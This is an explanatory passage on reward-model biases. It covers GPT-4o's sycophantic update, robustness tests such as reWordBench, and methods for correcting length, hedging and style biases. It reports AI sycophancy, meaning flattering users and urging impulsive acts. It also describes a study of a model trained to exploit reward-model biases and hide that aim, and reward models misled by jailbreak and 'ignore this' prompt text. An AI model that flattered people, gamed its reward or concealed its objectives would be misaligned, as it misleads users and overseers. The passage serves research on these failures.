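On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

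OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

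A made-up example shows how adding a new signal can reverse a choice even when the old signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a candid response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, and the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid response wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering response wins by 0.75 to 0.60. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

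OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the update's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the test results are good. Asking users was a poor check because a preference for agreement would affect both the training signal and the test.

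OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement on the same events, adds that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments with grading instructions also suggest this.

### Rewording the input

Rewording a question without adding an opinion gives the reward model even less reason to change its ranking. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rankings hold under 28 kinds of change to the prompts and responses in RewardBench. Some changes, such as paraphrases, keep the meaning. Others, such as typos, may make the text worse but should affect both responses equally. In either case, the better response should still rank higher.

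They tested seven reward models and three LLM judges, all among the leading models of late 2024. Putting the text in quotation marks made little difference to most of them. The table shows some of the largest drops in how often a model picked the better response, where chance is 50%.

| Change | Text altered | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each letter moved two places along the alphabet | Prompt | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
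| Better response quoted first, with an instruction to ignore it | Prompt | URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 44% |
| Jailbreak text added to a harmful request | Prompt | Self-taught-evaluator-70B (judge) | 91% | 8% |
| Some letters replaced by identical-looking ones | Both | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% |
| Correct code labelled "bad" on each line, wrong code "good" | Responses | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |

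In the first three rows, the responses are identical before and after, so the change in prompt caused every ranking flip. The figures show only the net change, so a fall from 92% to 19% means that at least 73% of the pairs flipped, and more did if any flipped the other way.

A model that couldn't decode the shifted letters and picked at random would be right half the time. GRM-Llama3-8B was right only 19% of the time, so when it couldn't read the prompt properly, it must have relied on something more common in the worse responses.

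Ordinary users would never try several of these changes, and some arguably alter the task. Jailbreak text, for example, is an elaborate instruction to ignore safety rules. The test still counts a refusal as the better response, which is a judgement about how chatbots should behave rather than about meaning. Paraphrases are more realistic. When a language model paraphrased both the prompt and the responses, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91% to 75%. Some of that drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, for instance by obscuring the detail that made one response better.

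The changes also reordered the models. The reward model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

### Training on paraphrases

To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each response in a training set and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. The training loss for each response is:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

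Here s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase of response y, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is close to a numerical form of Broome's requirement of indifference, since it is zero only when two versions of the same content get the same score. A model that gave every text the same score would also make this term zero, so the first term is needed to keep the scores tied to quality.

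The penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost to the 28 changes on chat prompts, from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary prompts and from 16.6 to 8.7 on difficult ones. On reasoning tasks, the loss fell from 20.7 to 15.8 points. The penalty also helped with changes very unlike paraphrasing, such as quoting the response with an instruction to ignore it. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples without the penalty helped less.

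The penalty made scores more stable across wordings but lowered accuracy on unaltered text, for example from 70.6% to 66.4% on the difficult chat prompts. On altered text, the penalized model was more accurate for chat and reasoning but slightly less accurate for safety (73.1% instead of 75.3%).

Paraphrasing the prompts instead of the responses worked less well in preliminary experiments. Requiring a response to get the same score under two wordings of a prompt is also stricter than necessary for a stable ranking. The scores and the gaps between them can change, as long as no gap changes sign.

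### The order of answer options

A reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't favour a response for being shown first or last, as LLM judges often do. But a prompt may list several possible answers, and Fein and colleagues found that their order affects the scores.

In one test, the prompt ended with "The answer is either", followed by four options, and the response was just one of the options. The researchers compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last. On school mathematics, the difference was 24.3 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, 18.2 for AllenAI's model and 37.2 for DeBERTa. On academic questions, it was only 1.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, and on the mixed reasoning tasks it was zero. The four newer models generally did better when the correct option came first, and DeBERTa when it came last.

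Multiple-choice questions with lettered options gave similar results. DeBERTa's accuracy varied most with the position of the correct answer. Skywork-Llama-8B was again steadier on academic questions than on mathematics. The responses in this version also name the letter, so a preference for a particular letter could explain part of the effect.

Changing the order of options in a quiz question clearly doesn't justify scoring an answer differently. In other prompts, the order can carry information. For example, someone who asks for a dinner recipe with "fish, chicken or maybe beef" has probably put their favourite first.

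### When an opinion is evidence

Most people would change their answer to a question about a rare bird if an ornithologist disagreed with them, so it would be odd to require a reward model to ignore an ornithologist's disagreement. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that how far a model should adjust to a user's beliefs is a nuanced question.

A simple case shows when a suggestion should flip a ranking. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the scorer gives the first a probability p of being correct. The user suggests the second. If users who offer opinions on such questions are right with probability u, whichever answer is correct, then by Bayes' rule the second answer is now more likely when:

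(1 − p) × u > p × (1 − u)

This simplifies to u > p. The suggestion should change the ranking only if the user's reliability exceeds the scorer's confidence in its own answer. If the scorer gives its own answer a 60% chance and users are right 80% of the time, the user's answer has about a 73% chance of being right and should rank first. If the scorer gives its own answer a 99% chance, the user's answer has only about a 4% chance.

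Fein and colleagues tried to exclude reasonable deference by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly on its own. But a model can pick the right option by luck or with low confidence, so some of the changed answers in their test could still be reasonable deference. This explanation is less plausible for a model that follows wrong suggestions on half of the mathematics questions it had answered correctly, unless its confidence was low on most of them.

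The value of u depends on the user and the subject. A patient who reports a headache is nearly always right about having one. Many people who volunteer an opinion on the capital of Australia may wrongly believe it is Sydney, so a user's suggestion of Sydney is weak evidence. If the user adds "I'm really not sure", u should be lower still. A reward model trained on one general pattern of agreement would miss these differences.

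Some opinions describe what the user wants instead of making a claim about the world. "I prefer poems that rhyme" is a good reason to rank a rhyming poem higher. "I wrote this poem myself" may be a reason to phrase criticism kindly, but it doesn't affect whether the third line scans.

A user's mistaken opinion can also change which correct answer is best. If the user only asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is enough. If the user adds that they believe it is Sydney, it is more useful to name Canberra and explain that Sydney is the largest city. A reward model may therefore reorder the correct answers when the user adds the opinion, but it shouldn't rank "Sydney" above them.

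## What selection and training do with a biased score

Best-of-N selection passes a scorer's biases on to the reader, and a simple model shows how much quality this costs. Suppose a language model writes 16 responses to a prompt. Each has a quality q and a style s, which vary independently, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is

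r = q + b × s

where b is the weight it gives to style. An unbiased scorer has b = 0.

### The best of 16 responses

The calculation takes three steps:

1. The highest of 16 independent draws from such a bell curve averages about 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), so the winning score averages 1.77 × √(1 + b²).
2. Quality supplies 1 part in 1 + b² of the variance in scores, so a response with score r has an expected quality of r / (1 + b²). Its expected style is b × r / (1 + b²).
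3. Putting the winning score into these two formulas gives an expected quality of 1.77 / √(1 + b²) and an expected style of 1.77 × b / √(1 + b²).

| Weight on style (b) | Average winning score | Average quality of the pick | Average style of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

The winning score rises down the table while the quality falls. With b = 2, picking from 16 responses gives slightly lower average quality than an unbiased scorer gets from three (0.85). Adding more responses raises the quality slowly. With b = 2 and 64 responses, the average is 1.05, about what an unbiased scorer gets from four.

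In this model even a very biased scorer beats a random pick, because quality still counts for something and style does no harm. That changes if style and quality are correlated among the candidates. With a correlation of ρ, the expected quality of the pick is

1.77 × (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ)

When b = 2 and a writer's more stylish responses tend to be better (ρ = 0.5), the scorer's pick has an average quality of 1.33. With a different writer, whose more stylish responses tend to be worse (ρ = −0.6), the same scorer's pick has an average quality of −0.22, which is worse than choosing at random.

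### How training goes further

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than selection can. Lamparth and colleagues derive a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, given scores of this kind. In the independent case, that policy raises average quality by 1/β and average style by b/β. With b = 2 and β = 0.5, quality rises by 2 and style by 4. Best-of-N selection would need more than 100,000 candidates per prompt to shift style that far.

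The model lets quality rise without limit, which makes training look better than it would on the many real tasks where quality has a ceiling. Once a policy answers "Canberra" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, it can't raise its score by being more correct, but it may still be able to raise it with bold text or a more confident tone. Late in training, style may therefore be the easiest thing left to improve.

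A policy doesn't learn every bias in its reward model, because it receives rewards only for text it produces. If it never produces triple-spaced text, for example, it can't learn to use triple spacing, even if the reward model favors it.

Knowledge of the biases could remove that obstacle. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on synthetic documents that attributed 52 invented biases to reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and held out the rest. The finished model also exploited held-out biases. It seemed to have learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

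The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this aim, then asked four teams who didn't know about it to investigate. Three teams found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal signals. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a score in ways that go beyond the biases training rewarded, but because the researchers installed the objective deliberately, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

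### Subtracting an attribute's estimated effect

Developers can try to correct a biased score before using it. All the corrections below still give each response one number, so the ranking stays transitive whether or not a correction removes the bias.

The obvious correction is to estimate b and subtract the style bonus. In the model above, a perfect estimate restores the average quality to 1.77. Overestimating b does as much harm as an uncorrected bias the size of the error. If b is 1 but the developers subtract 2, the remaining weight is −1, and the pick has an average quality of 1.25, the same as before the correction.

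The estimate of b will be too high if good responses also tend to have more of the attribute. A straight line fitted to score against style then has a slope of b + ρ, because the slope includes the effect of the quality that comes with style. Suppose b is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5 in the data used for the fit. Subtracting 0.7 times style from the score then leaves style with a weight of −0.5. If style and quality are independent among the candidates, the average quality of the selected response falls from 1.73 without the correction to 1.58 with it.

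Shinoda and colleagues compared two such corrections for length on FsfairX, the reward model that scored the invented "autumn hormone" higher. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other, post-hoc reward calibration, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from its score. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard ones. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

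| Scorer | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | +39 |
| With a fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | +23 |
| With the fitted curve subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | −20 |
| With bias-related neurons held fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% | +40 |

Subtracting the curve reversed the bias. FsfairX had favoured elaborate responses, and the corrected scorer favoured plain ones about half as strongly. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have thought the correction did nothing.

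The method in the last row adjusts neurons, the individual units of the network, inside the reward model. Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words shared with the prompt. They then held those neurons at their median values for every response. This affected less than 2% of the neurons and corrected the example about leaves, where the true answer now scores −3.0625, above the false one at −3.1250.

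A style bias inflates accuracy on easy pairs, so a correction that removed the bias should lower that accuracy. Their method, unlike the other two, barely lowers it, which they count as a strength. The unchanged gap suggests that most of FsfairX's preference for elaborate responses survived.

The researchers also used each version of FsfairX to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the resulting pairs. With the fixed penalty, the trained model's responses were about a fifth shorter than with the uncorrected scorer. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 49.7% to 46.9%, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.8% to 44.0%. The neuron method raised both win rates by less than 2 points and barely changed response length.

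### Removing a direction from the model's activations

Fein and colleagues remove a bias from the internal signal that the reward model turns into a score. This signal is a list of numbers, h, and the score is a weighted sum of them. To find the part that represents verbosity, the researchers:

1. run the reward model on verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems,
2. average the internal signals of each group,
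3. subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p.

When the reward model scores a new response, the method replaces h with h − (p · h)p, where p · h measures how far the signal h points along p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new signal is (0, 4). Because the score is a weighted sum of h's entries, this subtracts a multiple of p · h from the score. This method therefore also corrects the score by subtraction, but the amount depends on the reward model's internal signal of verbosity instead of on a word count.

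It worked well on the mathematics problems used earlier to test for length bias. Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 81.4% when the correct solution was verbose and hardly changed when the correct solution was concise. DeBERTa's accuracy when the correct solution was verbose fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as expected once the bonus for length is removed.

Applying the method to a direction for hedging had a larger effect. Hedging a correct answer had lowered the five models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points, and afterwards it changed accuracy by less than 4 points in each model. The four newer models also came to prefer a hedged wrong answer to an unhedged one, in 60% to 70% of cases on average. The same method fails for agreement with the user, as the previous section described.

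Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed. It was 70.1% before either correction, 69.3% after removing the length direction and 70.1% after removing the hedging direction. But in Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the hedging direction shrank the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses from 10.7 to 7.6 points. This change in scale doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but it does affect reinforcement learning, because with the same β the KL penalty now counts for roughly 1.4 times as much relative to the scores.

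### The two length corrections in best-of-N selection

Both papers report a test of direction removal and curve subtraction under best-of-N selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. For mathematics, the table shows how often the pick was correct. For general instructions from AlpacaEval, it shows the length-controlled win rate of the corrected scorer's picks against the uncorrected scorer's, so 50% means no change.

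| Reward model | Maths, uncorrected | Maths, direction removed | Maths, curve subtracted | Instructions, direction removed | Instructions, curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 51.7% | 48.2% |
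| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Subtracting the curve cut the average size of the correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 by its designers' measure, which pools responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, all four newer models ended up with a negative correlation on AlpacaEval and a positive one on mathematics. A likely reason for the mathematics result is that harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes down and subtracting it rewards length.

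Removing the direction did better overall, but its average gain in mathematics, from 62.1% to 62.8%, came entirely from DeBERTa. The other four models' scores already had almost no correlation with length on these problems. On general instructions, the method helped four models and hurt AllenAI's. It weakened that model's correlation between length and score as intended, from −0.061 to −0.011, but the model's picks still got worse.

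Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this comparison is between their own method and a competing one. They also tested the competing method at one fixed setting, although its designers let the user choose the strength of the correction. The failures on the right-hand side of the table are still informative, because that setting is the one that brings the pooled correlation close to zero.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

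Another option is to retrain the reward model on examples in which the response with the attribute loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the original training data in which neither response had a given attribute, such as jargon. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the losing response to add the attribute, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner. They mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the new examples wouldn't dominate.

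Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, and scores on RewardBench, the older benchmark, hardly changed. The results varied by attribute:

- For vagueness, disagreement fell by 22.8 points.
- For jargon, it fell by 17.1 points.
- For length, it fell by 3.4 points.
- For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.
- For sycophancy, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had no excess preference for lists or flattery to remove.

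The design of the new pairs makes this hard to avoid. The attribute always appears in the losing response, so the pairs train the reward model to penalize lists, when the aim was for it to give lists only as much weight as readers do. Adding the attribute to some winning responses too would have come closer to meeting the requirement of indifference.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

A correction that suits one set of prompts can be wrong for another. Liu and colleagues, who built the Arena-StyleConflict test, designed their BiasReducer method to choose corrections for each new dataset. It prepares a separate correction for each attribute in advance:

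1. A small added network learns to detect each attribute in the reward model's internal signals. It learns from natural differences between responses and from rewrites that change one attribute.
2. For each attribute, the method finds how to adjust the weights that turn the internal signal into a score. It uses the adjustment that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a set amount.
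3. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly each one varies with the scores and by how much its correction would change them. It adds the two ranks and applies the corrections for the attributes that come out on top.

The last step needs only responses and their scores, not preference labels. Combining several corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict. A method that retrains the reward model gained between 4 and 5 points on each benchmark.

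These tests can't detect overcorrection well. Arena-StyleConflict contains only votes for the shorter response, so a reward model that had learned to penalize length itself would also score higher. Ranking attributes by their influence also doesn't separate a bias from a good reason. If scores in a dataset of medical questions vary strongly with confidence because the confident answers are the correct ones, the method has no labels that would show this.

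The policies' responses provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues used the original and corrected versions of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning with two small language models. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the responses from the corrected version as less verbose and less sycophantic than those from the original, and about equal in quality. A grader that checks for verbosity and sycophancy can still miss changes in other attributes, a problem that Lamparth and colleagues study.

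### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues' concern is what they call bias substitution. Developers correct one bias, and the policy they train on the corrected score shifts in some other irrelevant attribute while its true quality stays the same or falls. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (tokens / 100)

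They used three values of λ, with four training runs of 600 steps for each. In these runs, the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write four responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With λ = 8, a response gains 2.7 points by being 34 tokens shorter, more than this reward model's average bonus for a list in a how-to answer.

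The researchers then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and on trivia questions from TriviaQA. For the trivia questions, the policies answered in their own words and stated how likely each answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
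| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, from 204 tokens to 170, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while accuracy on trivia fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success.

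The drop in accuracy is statistically clear at λ = 8, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without the penalty. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy are at or within the margin of error. Neither setting significantly changed how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

In Lamparth and colleagues' explanation, a length penalty discourages hedges because they take up tokens, and the reward model already scores them lower, so the policy drops them and sounds more certain. This fits the rise in confidence but doesn't explain why the policy got more answers wrong, since leaving out "I think" doesn't change an answer, and accuracy moved much more than confidence did. Perhaps the policy also learned to skip useful reasoning, or to refuse more often, which the researchers didn't measure. They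 also didn't test directly whether the change happened because the reward model gives confident answers higher scores. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that one bias replaced another.

It also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. In related work, other researchers trained three larger policies with a fixed length penalty. The remaining fault was needless refusals, but the researchers didn't compare how often these occurred with and without the penalty.

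Side effects like these are likely whenever attributes occur together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to online posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery in such conversations even if nobody rewarded flattery.

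### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers usually check a correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere or did harm. This holds even if developers know the true quality of every response in the set.

A version of the proof's example shows why. Each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all measured in standard deviations from the average, and only quality matters. The reward model's score is the sum of the three, and the correction removes length. The correction looks successful in the audit set, where the three attributes are unrelated. The score no longer depends on length, and its correlation with true quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

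Suppose four teams each use this reward model to train a different starting model. Quality and confidence are unrelated in the responses of all four models, but length is correlated with different things. The last two columns compare training on the corrected score with training on the original score, for β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
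|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence shifts |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's short responses are more confident and its long ones are slightly better. The length bonus therefore favored less confident, slightly better responses, and removing it ends both effects. In the first row, long responses are worse, so removing the bonus helps. The reward model, the correction and the audit set are identical in all four rows, so any score computed on the audit set is identical too. The outcome depends on how attributes correlate in the responses of the model being trained, and the audit set contains no information about that.

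The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence where this table uses −0.5, so confidence falls in the proof but rises in the table. Lamparth and colleagues' definition counts a shift in either direction. In their example, quality falls because of its link to length, and confidence plays no part. "Substitution" in the formal sense therefore means that another attribute shifted and quality didn't improve, without implying that one caused the other.

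The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The audit responses come from a different source than the model being trained. If they come from that very model and β is known, developers can estimate the result of training by giving each audit response a weight of exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the model rarely wrote before.
- Training reaches the best possible policy under the KL penalty. Real training only approaches it.
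- The developers have a list of attributes and know which ones are irrelevant to quality. Preference data can't fully establish this.
- The outcome depends only on averages. A policy that became far too confident on half of its answers and far too hesitant on the rest would count as unchanged.

The proof's example uses bell curves and simple sums only to keep the calculation short. A more serious limit is that the theorem shows such cases exist, not that they are common. Audit scores are somewhat informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench predicted how well the resulting policies did, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Those correlations are strong enough to help choose among reward models, but too weak to certify that a particular correction worked.

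### What further measurement is enough

The remedy is to look at what the policies write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can identify the outcome if they compare responses from a policy optimized on the original score with responses from one optimized on the corrected score, and measure:

- the change in average true quality,
- the change in the average of every other attribute on the list of irrelevant ones.

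The proof is short because these two measurements define the outcomes in the table. In practice, developers can use best-of-N selection or a brief training run in place of full training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with two or more unrelated starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend reporting how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, since accuracy doesn't measure that.

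If quality falls, the developers can look for the cause by applying only part of the correction, say a quarter, a half and three quarters, and checking whether any of these beats no correction. If one does, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful along with the bias, and weakening it won't help.

Among 30 published works on correcting such biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough to establish success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in some of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Twelve others showed that the resulting policies gave better responses but didn't report what happened to the other attributes. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of their policies' responses.

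Measuring true quality is the hard part of the remedy. Developers can check trivia and mathematics responses against known answers, but for a condolence letter they need people or an LLM judge, and either may share the reward model's biases. The certificate also covers only the attributes on the list. A test that tracked length, confidence and sycophancy would not detect that a policy had started to invent quotations.
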